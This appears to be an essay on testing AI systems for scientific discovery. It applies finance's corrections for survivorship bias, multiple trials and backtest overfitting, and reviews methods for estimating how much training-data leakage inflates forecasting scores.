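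A system that explains every anomaly by an unseen planet would pass a test on Neptune. One that always proposes a new law of gravity might make some progress on a test on Mercury. Neither result would show that the system can tell which kind of explanation an anomaly needs. The tester has to give each system both problems to find that out.

General relativity, quantum theory and evolution all overturned accepted ideas, so a test made up of famous discoveries favours a system that tends to reject accepted ideas. Like the bold funds in the example above, such a system looks skilled because the tester has left out the cases where boldness failed.

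A tester who knows the target also knows that the question has an answer, so it is worth running the system for another week or rewording the prompt and trying again. An astronomer looking for Vulcan in 1878 had to decide whether to continue without knowing whether it existed. Under Benrimoh and colleagues' procedure, a system fails if it reports that it can't solve the problem, but that report might be the best answer available to a question whose premise was wrong.

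### Scoring false alarms

The repair is to take the open questions of a period, including those that led nowhere, and score wrong endorsements as well as right ones. Suppose a tester collects 100 bold proposals that scientists were debating at some date. Ten later proved right and 90 failed. Two systems read the evidence available at the time and decide which proposals to endorse:

| | System A | System B |
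|---|---|---|
| Successful proposals endorsed (hits) | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Failed proposals endorsed (false alarms) | 72 of 90 | 9 of 90 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 80% | 10% |
| Hit rate / false-alarm rate | 1 | 6 |
| Share of endorsed proposals that proved right | 10% | 40% |

On the ten successes alone, system A looks better. But it endorses 80% of successes and failures alike, so its endorsement carries no information about whether a proposal is right. An endorsement from system B multiplies the odds that a proposal is right by six. Including the failures also makes the comparison more reliable, because a difference between 72 and 9 out of 90 is much harder to attribute to chance than a difference between 8 and 6 out of 10.

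The last row depends on the mix of successes and failures among the proposals. If the tester had included 10 of each, about 86% of system B's endorsements would have been right. Nobody knows the true mix in science, so the hit rate and false-alarm rate are better measures.

This version tests judgement, since the system doesn't have to invent anything. To test invention too, the tester could have the system write its own proposals and give each a probability, with the same number of attempts for every question. A wrong proposal should count as a false alarm only if the system gave it a high probability. Scientists have to consider many ideas that turn out to be wrong, and a test that penalized every wrong proposal would favour a system that proposes nothing.

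Some false alarms are also reasonable. Thirteen years after the discovery of Neptune, another unseen planet was a sensible explanation for Mercury's orbit, and a very able system might well have endorsed it. A fair test would compare the system's false-alarm rate with that of the scientists of the time, which was not zero.

### Choosing the failures

N-rays would make a good control if the as-of date is right. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, which he detected by a slight brightening of a faint spark. Dozens of other scientists reported seeing its effects, but many outside France could not. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and secretly removed a prism that was supposed to bend the rays. The observers, working in a dark room, kept reporting the same results. A system with an as-of date in early 1904 would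 have to weigh the conflicting reports, but the question became much easier after Wood published his account that September.

Other theories faded without a decisive experiment. In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms are rings swirling in the ether, like smoke rings. British physicists worked on the mathematics for more than twenty years, then gradually lost interest. Interest in mechanical models of the ether itself, with its supposed wheels or spinning tops, faded similarly. Scientists rarely publish a paper announcing that they have given up on a theory, so the final result is missing, as it was for Shumway's delisted shares. The tester has to assign one by a fixed rule, for example that a theory failed if the standard textbooks had dropped it fifty years later.

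Including failures does not protect the test against leaked hindsight. A modern model's training data includes accounts of Blondlot's mistake as well as Einstein's success, so the model could endorse relativity, reject N-rays and get a perfect score from memory.

Famous failures are also survivors of a kind, because people remember them for their good stories. Most wrong theories were duller, and hardly anyone has written about them since. A tester who picks failures from memory will probably choose ones that now look absurd, which would make the measured false-alarm rate too low.

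A better test would use lists that people made at the time, the equivalent of an index's members as of 1990. Scientific academies, for example, published prize questions. In 1879 the Prussian Academy asked for experimental evidence on a part of Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, a problem that helped lead Heinrich Hertz to radio waves. The tester would include every question that an academy set over several decades, whether or not anyone answered it. Software can also generate a larger sample of questions from all the literature up to a given date.

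### What libraries kept

The training text has its own survivorship bias. Libraries and digitization projects can't keep everything, and what they keep depends partly on what later readers valued. Editors have collected, transcribed and annotated Einstein's letters and notebooks, but they have done this for few of his rivals. Some failed theories are like the small funds without monthly returns, because historians know their names but a model builder can't download the papers. A model trained on what remains may overestimate how prominent the ideas that later succeeded were at the time.

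Reprints have a similar effect. If a book became famous after the as-of date, publishers may have reissued it many times, and a collection that dates each copy by its first edition could include it repeatedly. The book's later success would then give its text extra weight in the training data, even though the words themselves are old. Builders can correct this by removing duplicates.

Science also has a counterpart to backfill. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, in the journal of a local natural history society. Few biologists noticed the paper until 1900, when several botanists obtained similar results and found it. A tester assembling a small library for a genetics test with an as-of date of 1890 would almost certainly include it. Its date is correct, and a biologist in 1890 could have read it, but hardly any would have known it was worth reading.

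Jorion and Schwarz's method would leave Mendel's paper out until 1900, when it joined the literature that biologists used. That seems too strict, since libraries already had the journal. A fairer solution is to include the paper only if the library also contains the rest of that journal and others like it, so that the system has to notice Mendel's paper among many reports on local plants and weather.

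### Questions nobody listed

The comparison with finance is limited because an exchange has a complete list of the companies whose shares it traded, while science has no complete list of its questions. Lists from the period contain only the questions that somebody thought worth writing down. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 while experimenting with electrical discharges in glass tubes, and no academy had asked for a ray that could photograph bones. Most physicists likewise treated the equality of inertial and gravitational mass as a fact rather than a problem. A test drawn from prize questions would therefore leave out many discoveries whose main achievement was posing the question, which are the kind Wolf and Hassabis care about most.

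Failure is also less final in science than in business. In 1912 Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had drifted apart. Most geologists rejected the idea for decades, then accepted a version of it in the late 1960s after new evidence from the ocean floor. A tester in 1950 would have counted an endorsement of Wegener as a false alarm, but a tester today would count it as a hit. The fifty-year rule would have counted his theory as a failure, because most geologists still rejected it in 1962. Testers should therefore state the date at which they judge outcomes, and recheck the scores if the accepted answer changes.

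## How does finance correct for many trials and selective reporting?

Even with a fair question, a tester can bias the result by publishing only the runs that worked. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a swindle. Suppose a fund manager emails 1,024 investors, telling half of them that share prices will rise next month and the other half that they will fall. Each month he drops everyone who got the wrong forecast and repeats the trick with the rest. After ten months, one investor has received ten correct forecasts in a row and may be willing to trust him with her savings.

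She can't detect the swindle by checking her forecasts, because all of them were correct. She would have to know about the other 1,023 people. Bailey and colleagues call publishing a backtest without the number of trials behind it "a similar kind of fraud", though they think most people who do so believe in their results.

### The best of many worthless rules

Suppose a researcher tests N trading rules that all have no value. Each gets a score that varies by chance around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, following the normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The average score will be close to 0, but the researcher reports the highest. If the trials are independent, its expected value is approximately:

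expected highest score ≈ (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For ten rules, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.963) is 1.79, so the result is 0.423 × 1.28 + 0.577 × 1.79, or about 1.6. For 100 rules it is about 2.5, and for 1,000 it is about 3.3.

A single worthless rule would score 2.5 or more only about 0.6% of the time, so a reader who thinks the researcher tried one rule will be impressed. A researcher can also easily run many trials. A rule with seven on-off settings has 128 versions, and if all of them are worthless, the best still has an expected score of about 2.6.

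### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Analysts usually score an investment strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns. They normally subtract the return on a safe investment, such as government debt, from each period's return before calculating the ratio, then annualize it by multiplying by the square root of the number of periods in a year. A strategy that beats the safe investment by 1% a month on average, with a monthly standard deviation of 4%, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.25 × √12, or 0.87.

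Over a one-year backtest, the Sharpe ratio of a worthless rule varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1, so the formula above applies directly. Over y years the standard deviation falls to 1/√y. Bailey and colleagues use this to calculate how much data a search needs. With five years of data, a researcher who tries 45 independent worthless rules should expect the best to have a Sharpe ratio of 1. With two years of data, the researcher should expect the same result after trying only about seven.

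Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned this into a test of the winning rule. It works as follows:

1. Record the Sharpe ratio of every trial. Let N be the number of independent trials and V the variance of their ratios.
2. Multiply √V by the expected highest score for N trials. This gives SR₀, the ratio that the best of N worthless rules would be expected to reach.
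3. Measure how far the winner's ratio, SR, exceeds SR₀, allowing for the length of the backtest and the shape of its returns.

DSR = Φ[ (SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃SR + (γ₄ − 1)SR²/4) ]

Φ converts a score back into a probability. T is the number of returns, and both ratios are per period rather than annual. The skewness, γ₃, is negative when large losses are more common than large gains. The kurtosis, γ₄, is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme returns are more frequent.

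The shape of the returns matters because a strategy can earn small, steady profits for years before a rare, very large loss. In *The Sharp Razor*, López de Prado (2017) describes a fund with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.59 over two years. The confidence that its true ratio is above zero would be 98.2% if its returns were normally distributed, but is 91.3% given their actual skewness and kurtosis.

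*Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) gives an example in which an analyst tries 100 strategies whose annual Sharpe ratios have a variance of 0.5. The best has a ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 trading days, with a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. The annual benchmark, SR₀, is √0.5 × 2.53, or 1.79. Dividing by √250 gives daily ratios of 0.158 for the strategy and 0.113 for the benchmark. Multiplying the difference, 0.045, by √1,249 and dividing by 1.24 gives 1.28, so the deflated Sharpe ratio is Φ(1.28), or 0.90.

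The strategy therefore fails the usual 95% standard. If the analyst had tried only 46 strategies, this one would have barely passed. A reader who assumed a single trial would have set the benchmark at zero and calculated a confidence above 99.99%.

The chance that a strategy with a deflated ratio of 0.90 is good need not be 90%, because it also depends on how common good strategies are. In the same way, the meaning of a pass in a discovery test depends on the odds beforehand. The number of trials, N, is also hard to decide. A rule based on the average price over 20 days and one based on 21 days make almost the same trades, so they hardly count as two trials. Analysts often group similar trials and count the groups.

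### The probability of backtest overfitting

While the deflated Sharpe ratio tests a single winning rule, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, test the procedure that chose the rule. They measure how often the rule that did best in one half of the data ranks below the median in the other half.

Suppose a researcher tries three rules over four quarters, with these profits:

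| Rule | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 9 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Rule X has the highest total. The four quarters can be split in six ways into two for picking the winner and two for testing it. In the three splits that use the first quarter for picking, X wins and then comes last in the test. In the other three, Y wins and then comes second in the test. The winner falls below the middle in three of six splits, so the probability of backtest overfitting is 50%.

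With real data, Bailey and colleagues suggest dividing the history into 16 blocks, which gives 12,870 splits. They tried the method on 1,000 days of random prices, searching 8,800 versions of a rule that trades on particular days of the month. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a test that ignored the search gave less than a 1% chance that its true ratio was below zero, but the probability of overfitting was 55%. When they added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the best version's ratio rose only slightly, to 1.54, while the probability of overfitting fell to 13%.

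The method depends on the researcher reporting every trial. Leaving out bad trials makes the overfitting look smaller, and adding rules that were certain to fail makes the winner look better. The method can't detect look-ahead bias, because a rule that uses tomorrow's prices will win in both halves. If all the rules are about equally good, the winner may often rank low in the test even though it makes money.

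### Data snooping

Data snooping means choosing a hypothesis after looking at the data that will test it. In 1990 the economists Andrew Lo and Craig MacKinlay showed that it can distort results even when a researcher runs only one test. Suppose a researcher has read that small companies' shares did unusually well, and sorts the same shares into portfolios by company size to test a theory of returns. Combining shares averages out most of their random ups and downs, but not those that happened to correlate with size, so a slight chance correlation can produce a highly significant result. The idea of sorting by size came from people who had already examined the data, so their trials in effect count as the researcher's own.

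In 2000 the economist Halbert White published the Reality Check, a test for the best of many rules that does not require the trials to be independent. The researcher calculates how much each rule beat a benchmark on each day. A computer then builds thousands of artificial histories by drawing blocks of days at random, using the same days for every rule, and shifts the results so that no rule has a real advantage. It records the best rule's score in each history. If that score is at least as high as the real winner's in 20% of the histories, the winner's p-value is 20%, which is the probability of the best rule doing that well by chance.

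White, Ryan Sullivan and Allan Timmermann applied this test to nearly 8,000 trading rules, using a century of American share prices. The best rule passed for the years up to 1986 but did not beat the market over the following ten years. Peter Hansen later modified the test so that adding very bad rules would not hide a good one. Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf extended it to identify which rules beat the benchmark, rather than testing only the best one.

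### A higher bar for significance

A simpler correction is to demand stronger evidence from each result. Researchers often accept a result if its t-ratio, the estimate divided by its standard error, is above about 2. If there were no real effect, chance would produce a t-ratio at least that far from zero about 5% of the time. *Backtesting* points out that this standard doesn't work for someone who tries 100 variables, because a few will pass by chance.

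For a trading strategy, the t-ratio is roughly the annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. A Sharpe ratio of 1 over nine years gives a t-ratio of 3 and a p-value of 0.27%. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. With 100 tests, the adjusted p-value is 27%, which corresponds to a t-ratio of 1.1 and a Sharpe ratio of 0.37.

Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2014), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, applied such corrections to 316 factors, variables that researchers had proposed to explain why some shares earn more than others. They compared three correction methods on ten invented p-values: 4.66%, 3.00%, 2.71%, 1.28%, 0.85%, 0.84%, 0.60%, 0.05% and two that round to zero. Each would be significant at the 5% level if tested alone.

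- The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false discovery, called the family-wise error rate, to 5%. Each p-value must be at most 5% / 10, or 0.5%, and three pass.
- Holm's correction has the same aim but loosens the limit step by step, to 5% / 9 for the second-smallest p-value, 5% / 8 for the third, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Four pass.
- The Benjamini–Hochberg–Yekutieli correction limits the expected share of false discoveries among all discoveries. Six pass.

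For the real factors, these methods gave minimum t-ratios of 3.78, 3.64 and 3.39, where the last method limited the share of false discoveries to 1%. These figures leave out factors that researchers tried but never published. Harvey and colleagues estimated from the pattern of published t-ratios that 71% of all factors tried were missing, and accounting for them raised the three minimums to 4.01, 3.96 and 3.68. They recommended requiring a t-ratio above 3, with a somewhat lower bar for factors derived from a theory, and concluded that most claimed findings in financial economics were probably false.

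### What happened out of sample

If a published result was only luck, it should disappear in later data. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 published predictors of share returns. Portfolios built on these predictors earned an average of 0.58% a month during the period covered by the original studies. Compared with that period, average returns were 26% lower between its end and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

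The first decline is an upper limit on the effect of selection, because some traders probably read drafts and started using the predictors before publication, which would also have reduced returns. McLean and Pontiff attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to traders who learned from the published papers. *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, an analysis of published predictors, found that the fall in the Sharpe ratio grew by 5 percentage points with each successive publication year. It also found larger falls for predictors with signs of overfitting, such as those that take many operations to calculate.

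Results from less selective sources are worse. Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, studied 888 algorithms that users had written and backtested on Quantopian, a website for amateur and professional traders. According to LeCompte's summary, *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies*, performance in backtests over 2010–2015 explained only 1–2% of the variation in performance from June 2015 to February 2016. Wiecki and colleagues also found that the more backtests a user had run on an algorithm, the further its later performance fell short of its backtests, as selection among trials would produce.

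The 1–2% figure is less bad than it sounds, because nine months is a very short test. If the algorithms' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, a five-year backtest would explain only about 9% of the variation over the next nine months, even without any overfitting. Investment banks' strategies also did badly in live trading. Alpha Architect (2018) describes a study of 215 of them, in which the median strategy's performance fell by 73% from its backtest.

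### The dispute over published results

Economists disagree about how many published predictors are false. In 2020, Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang tested 452 of them and found that 65% did not reach a t-ratio of 1.96, and 82% did not reach a stricter threshold of 2.78. In 2022, Andrew Chen and Tom Zimmermann rebuilt the 161 predictors that were clearly significant in the original papers, and 98% of them reached 1.96 again.

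The two results are compatible because the studies tested the predictors differently. Chen and Zimmermann followed the original methods, and their result shows that researchers seldom made up or miscalculated their findings. Hou and colleagues gave much less weight to very small companies, which are numerous but account for only a few per cent of the market's value, and included predictors that had never been clearly significant. Their result shows that many of the findings depend on shares that are hard to trade in large amounts.

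Repeating a calculation on the same data can't detect selection, however, since a lucky result will come out the same way again. In an earlier paper, *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (2018), Chen and Zimmermann estimated selection from the spread of returns across 156 published predictors. They argued that the spread was too wide for luck alone to explain, and that correcting for publication bias lowered the average return by only 12%. For predictors that had survived journal review, they thought a t-ratio of 1.8 was enough.

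Theis Jensen, Bryan Kelly and Lasse Pedersen also defended the literature in 2023. They analysed 153 factors together, so that evidence on one helped estimate similar ones, and concluded that more than 80% held up. They found that most of the factors worked in other countries, where the original researchers had not searched. This is stronger evidence against pure luck than recalculating the American results, because data from another country provide something close to a new test.

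The optimists have the better case on published factors, but that case doesn't extend to unreviewed backtests. Their methods also need more than a hundred results to compare. There are too few published tests of discovery by models with historical knowledge cutoffs to estimate this way how many failures went unreported.

### Disclosure rules

Regulators have approached selective reporting through rules on advertising. The US Securities and Exchange Commission treats a backtest as "hypothetical performance". Under its marketing rule, which investment advisers have had to follow since November 2022, an adviser may advertise a backtest only if it is relevant to the intended audience and the adviser explains its criteria, assumptions, risks and limitations. In September 2023 the commission fined nine advisers a total of $850,000 for showing hypothetical performance to the general public on their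 websites without the policies the rule requires.

The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, runs a voluntary code called the Global Investment Performance Standards, which deals mainly with real results. A firm that follows the code must put every fee-paying account it manages at its own discretion into at least one group of similar accounts, and must keep closed accounts in the group's past record. It may not extend its record by joining backtested returns to real ones.

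Neither the rule nor the standards specifically require a firm to state how many strategies it tried before choosing the one it advertises. A reader may therefore know every assumption behind a backtest and still be unable to work out its deflated Sharpe ratio.

### Counting the trials in a discovery test

In a test of discovery, a trial is any attempt that the tester could have reported as a success. Each new sample from the model is a trial, and so is each change of prompt, cutoff, model, judge or target discovery. For example, three models, two cutoffs, five prompts and four targets make 120 combinations, and 500 samples from each make 60,000 answers.

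Suppose a judge wrongly credits 0.5% of wrong answers as the discovery, and a model never produces the real one. The chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, where n is the number of independent samples:

| Samples | Chance of at least one false success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 500 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% |

With this judge, a tester's report that a model found general relativity in one of 500 samples is almost no evidence that the model is capable. Even if a capable model were certain to succeed at least once, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 / 0.92, or about 1.09, which would raise a 20% probability that the model is capable to 21%.

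To keep the chance of a false success in 500 samples below 5%, the judge would have to be wrong about no more than 0.01% of answers. To show that a judge is this accurate, we would have to test it on about 30,000 wrong answers, and it would have to reject them all. That is more theories of gravity than any human panel will grade.

It is more practical to have the system choose one final answer before anyone grades it. Even if it writes 500 drafts, the judge sees only one, so the chance of a false success stays at 0.5%. This also tests whether the system can recognize its own best idea, as a scientist must.

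Alternatively, the tester can report how many samples succeeded. In 500 wrong answers, the judge would credit 2.5 on average. If it credited 12, luck would be a poor explanation, because 12 or more false credits would occur less than once in 80,000 tests. But this calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent. A model often repeats itself, and a judge that reads curved spacetime into a vague sentence will probably do so every time the sentence appears. The tester should therefore group similar answers before counting them, as analysts group similar trading rules.

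Taking many samples does little harm when checking is reliable. In the Python experiment with talkie, each model had 100 attempts at a problem, but a program ran the answers, so few wrong ones could pass. The same is true of a computer-checked proof of an open mathematical problem, though estimating how often the system succeeds still requires knowing how many problems it attempted.

### Which corrections carry over

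Finance's practice of logging trials applies fully to AI tests and takes almost no effort, because the software that runs the model can record every prompt, setting and answer automatically. The published result should state how many trials there were, including abandoned runs and earlier versions of the model. This number matters for Hla's GPT-1900 because his most striking evidence is the model's best answers, and the "v6" in the name of one version suggests that he had made others. The sentence about light as "definite quantities" of energy is weaker evidence if he chose it from many sentences.

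Tests of AI discovery can also borrow the frozen protocol from finance. Before the first run, the tester writes down the model, prompt, number of samples, judge, pass criteria and target, and posts the document somewhere that gives it a public date. The tester records anything tried before then in the log and counts any later change as a new trial. This would stop a tester from trying two judges as different as the ones Mishra and colleagues used and reporting only the higher success rate.

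A holdout is more difficult to use. A tester could develop the prompts on older discoveries, such as electromagnetic induction, and then run the finished system once on general relativity. If the run fails and the tester adjusts the prompt and tries again, general relativity becomes part of the development data. Hindsight can affect even a single run. Bailey and colleagues object that experienced researchers know how markets moved in a held-out period and may use this knowledge without noticing. Harvey and colleagues likewise say that a genuine out-of-sample test needs future data.

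Some researchers in finance have therefore waited for new data. Bailey and colleagues praise David Leinweber and Jacob Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on the next six months of prices. A historical test can't replicate this kind of prospective test, but outsiders can choose its target after the builders have frozen the system, as Benrimoh and colleagues propose.

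Family-wise corrections can be used for AI discovery tests if the tester can estimate how often an incapable system would pass each trial. With the 120 combinations above and one final answer from each, limiting the chance of any false pass to 5% means allowing each combination a false-pass rate of about 0.04%. The tester can estimate part of the actual rate by giving the judge answers known to be wrong. But no correction for chance removes leakage. If the answer is in the training text, the model may pass in every combination, and the result will still look like very strong evidence of capability after a Bonferroni correction.

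The deflated Sharpe ratio requires a score for every trial and a measure of each score's uncertainty. A test on general relativity usually gives only a pass or a fail, so there is no spread of scores from which to calculate what the best of 120 worthless combinations would achieve. Marks out of 100 would provide a spread, but a single discovery still wouldn't show how much a system's mark varies between discoveries. The Reality Check and the probability of backtest overfitting have a similar problem because both require performance over many periods, which a single discovery can't provide.

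They would work with many discoveries. A tester with 100 targets and 20 prompts could put the targets in rows and the prompts in columns, choose the best prompt on 50 targets, and see how it ranks on the other 50. Repeating this over many random splits would give a probability of overfitting for prompts. The targets would have to be reasonably independent, so special relativity and mass-energy equivalence, both from 1905, should count as little more than one target.

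Even a careful tester can log only their own trials. If 30 teams each run one well-designed test with a 5% false-pass rate, and none of their systems can make the discovery, there is a 79% chance that at least one will pass. That team will probably publish, and the others may not. A public register of planned tests would let readers count the failures too, as clinical trial registers do.

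## How much does leakage inflate a score, and can it be subtracted?

Counting trials corrects for luck, but not for leakage. A tester who knew how much leakage had added to a score could subtract it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, try to do this for forecasting, where a model answers hundreds of dated yes-or-no questions and gets a score on each. They prove that a tester can't determine the amount from the scores alone, but can estimate it under certain assumptions, given either the date of the model's cutoff or a second model that can't have seen the answers.

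### Skill, recency and leakage

Zhang and Stadie grade forecasts by Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. They divide a model's performance in a backtest into three parts. Skill is what the tester wants to measure. Recency is the legitimate advantage of fresh background information, since training text that ends in June covers more of the background to a July election than to one the following March. Leakage is the advantage of training on text that describes the outcome.

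A model's scores get worse as its knowledge becomes less recent, even without leakage. This confounds the usual check for leakage, which compares scores on questions that resolved before and after the model's cutoff and treats worse scores after it as a sign of memorized answers. Zhang and Stadie showed this by testing five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff, so that no model could have memorized an outcome. They measured how far each model's Brier score beat that of people on forecasting sites, then compared the earlier and later halves of the questions. Four of the five models did better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061, which an auditor would have taken for leakage.

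The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff and therefore the shortest test period, and its gap was 0.017. When Zhang and Stadie limited all five models to that period, March to July 2026, every gap was 0.017 or less. They conclude that the original gaps came from recency, which matters more over a longer period. A change in the mix of questions may have contributed, but it would distort the usual check in the same way.

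They also take the smaller gaps as evidence that the stated cutoffs are right, which is less convincing. If a model's training text ran a few months past its stated cutoff, say to January 2026, the model would still show no gap from March onwards. Leakage could then have caused some of the original gaps.

### Why scores alone are not enough

Zhang and Stadie write the problem as:

observed error = honest error − leakage

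The honest error is the error the model would have made using only legitimate knowledge. The tester can observe it directly after the cutoff, where there is no leakage. Before the cutoff, the tester sees only the honest error minus the reduction due to leakage. An observed error of 0.15 could be an honest error of 0.15 with no leakage, or an honest error of 0.20 that leakage reduced by 0.05.

Leakage can't be negative in this model, and a Brier score can't exceed 1. If m is the observed error on a question, the average inflation B can therefore be anything in the range

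0 ≤ B ≤ average of (1 − m) over questions from before the cutoff

With an average observed error of 0.15, B could be anywhere from 0 to 0.85. Zhang and Stadie prove that every value in the range fits the data equally well. More questions would give a more exact value of m, but they wouldn't narrow the range.

The upper limit is unrealistic, because an honest error of 1 means being certain and wrong every time. A tester might assume that the honest model would do at least as well as someone who always answers 50% and scores 0.25. That narrows the range to between 0 and 0.10. But the assumption comes from outside the data, and 0.10 is still larger than any of the gaps above.

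Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a backtest is free of leakage. If the earlier questions were harder, leakage might have raised the score on them to match the score on the later ones.

### Partial memory

A model doesn't have to remember an outcome perfectly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie describe partial memory with a simple formula:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

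Here w is the share of the leaked signal that the model uses, from 0 to 1. Suppose the forecast without leakage is 0.3, the event happens, and w is 0.5. The forecast becomes 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, and the squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.1225. Full memorization (w = 1) would reduce the error to zero, so using half the signal gives 75% of the maximum reduction.

Leakage lowers the error by b₀w(2 − w), where b₀ is the honest squared error. When w is 0.3, the error falls by 51% as much as it would with full memorization. But if the honest forecast was 0.9 and the event happened, even full memorization lowers the error by only 0.01. Leakage therefore helps most when the outcome was surprising and the training text covered it well, and an average leakage rate for a whole test can hide this variation.

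The 75% figure depends on squaring the error. For tasks that a model either solves or doesn't, Zhang and Stadie suppose that the model reproduces a memorized solution with probability w and otherwise attempts the task without one, succeeding with probability p₀. Leakage then adds w(1 − p₀) to the success rate, so halving w halves the gain. The effect can still be very large when success without memorization is rare. If a model would find a theory without memorization in 2% of attempts and repeats a memorized version in 10%, it passes 11.8% of the time, and about 85% of its passes come from memory.

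### Estimating leakage from a jump at the cutoff

The first estimator compares a model's average error on questions that resolved just before the cutoff with its average error on questions that resolved just after. Without leakage, the error should change gradually over time, whereas memorized outcomes stop at the cutoff. If the error jumps from 0.14 to 0.19, the estimated effect of leakage at the cutoff is 0.05. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

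Estimating leakage from the jump in score at the training cutoff assumes that the cutoff date is right and that the questions on either side are similar. Even then, the jump can be too small to reflect all the leakage. Reports of events from the days before the cutoff may not have reached the training text in time. Other events are practically decided before they happen, such as an election with very one-sided polls, so a model can forecast them well even if its training text stopped just before the result.

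The jump also measures leakage only near the cutoff. To estimate leakage for older questions, the tester has to extend the post-cutoff trend backwards. When Zhang and Stadie tried this on dated programming problems, the correction for one version of GPT-4o ranged from −0.105 to +0.172, depending on the curve and period they used.

### Estimating leakage from a clean control model

The second estimator compares the model with another whose training text ended before any of the questions resolved. Suppose their average Brier scores are:

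| | Questions before the audited model's cutoff | Questions after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited model | 0.14 | 0.20 | +0.06 |
| Control model | 0.19 | 0.21 | +0.02 |

The control can't have memorized any outcomes, so its change of 0.02 must come from recency or harder questions. The tester attributes the other 0.04 to leakage and corrects the audited model's earlier score from 0.14 to 0.18. This method, called difference-in-differences, estimates the average effect of leakage over all the earlier questions. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* used an informal version of it to compare DeepSeek-V3.2 with GPT-5.1.

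The control can be better or worse than the audited model overall, but its error has to change by as much as the audited model's error would without leakage. A weak model may know too little for recency to make much difference. Its error then stays level, and the tester counts the audited model's benefit from recency as leakage. When Zhang and Stadie replaced a well-matched control, GPT-5, with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, their leakage estimate for a Qwen3.5 model rose from 0.020 to 0.055. If the control's error rises too much, the method underestimates leakage. The tester can check the match directly only on questions that resolved after both models' cutoffs.

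### Planted leaks

To test the estimators, Zhang and Stadie planted leaks of known size. They continued training two copies of a Qwen3.5 base model on the same 95 million tokens of text, mixed with invented news articles about forecasting questions that had resolved before April 2026. Only one model's articles gave the outcomes. The articles for each of the 988 questions appeared 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 times in the training text, with the number chosen at random.

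With no articles, the difference in Brier score between the two models was close to zero. One article improved the leaked model's score by about 0.01, 16 articles by about 0.04, and 64 articles by 0.063. With 64 articles, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula for partial memory predicted most of these gains well but overestimated the gain on the hardest questions, where the model had absorbed less of the leaked information.

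Leaks during pretraining have a similar effect. Zhang and Stadie reanalysed the Hubble models, which other researchers had trained on text containing test questions with their answers. Accuracy rose by about 1 percentage point with one copy of a question, 21 points with 16 copies and 40 points with 256.

The first estimator detected the planted leak. It measured a jump of 0.052 at the artificial cutoff in the leaked model and 0.012 in the other model. It found no positive jump in the leaked model at a date 120 days earlier. But the true average inflation was 0.024, so a tester who subtracted the whole jump would have removed more than twice the true inflation.

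The reason was a side effect of the planted articles. The answer to 83% of their questions was "no", so the leaked model shifted towards "no" on every question. This did little harm before the cutoff, where "no" was usually right, but made its forecasts worse after the cutoff, where "yes" was right 35.5% of the time. The jump included both the memorized answers before the cutoff and the worse forecasts after it. Real leaks are more varied and probably have less of this effect, but the experiment shows that the jump is better for detecting a leak than for correcting a score.

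### Results on leading models

Zhang and Stadie applied the second estimator to five models, using GPT-5 as the control and comparing questions that resolved before and after July 2025. A positive number means that the model did better on the earlier questions:

| Model | Simple gap | Gap after subtracting the control's | Smallest leak the test could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.098 |
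| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.024 | −0.016 | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.006 | −0.034 | 0.062 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.009 | −0.031 | 0.052 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.039 | 0.000 | 0.046 |

None of the corrected gaps is significantly above zero. But some of these models had cutoffs well after July 2025, and the comparison would not detect leakage that raised scores equally before and after that date.

When Zhang and Stadie used the first estimator to compare four models with models from other companies, they also found no significant jump at the four models' cutoffs. The smallest leaks these tests could reliably detect ranged from 0.053 to 0.111. The planted leak produced a jump of 0.052, so the tests could easily have missed a real leak of the same size.

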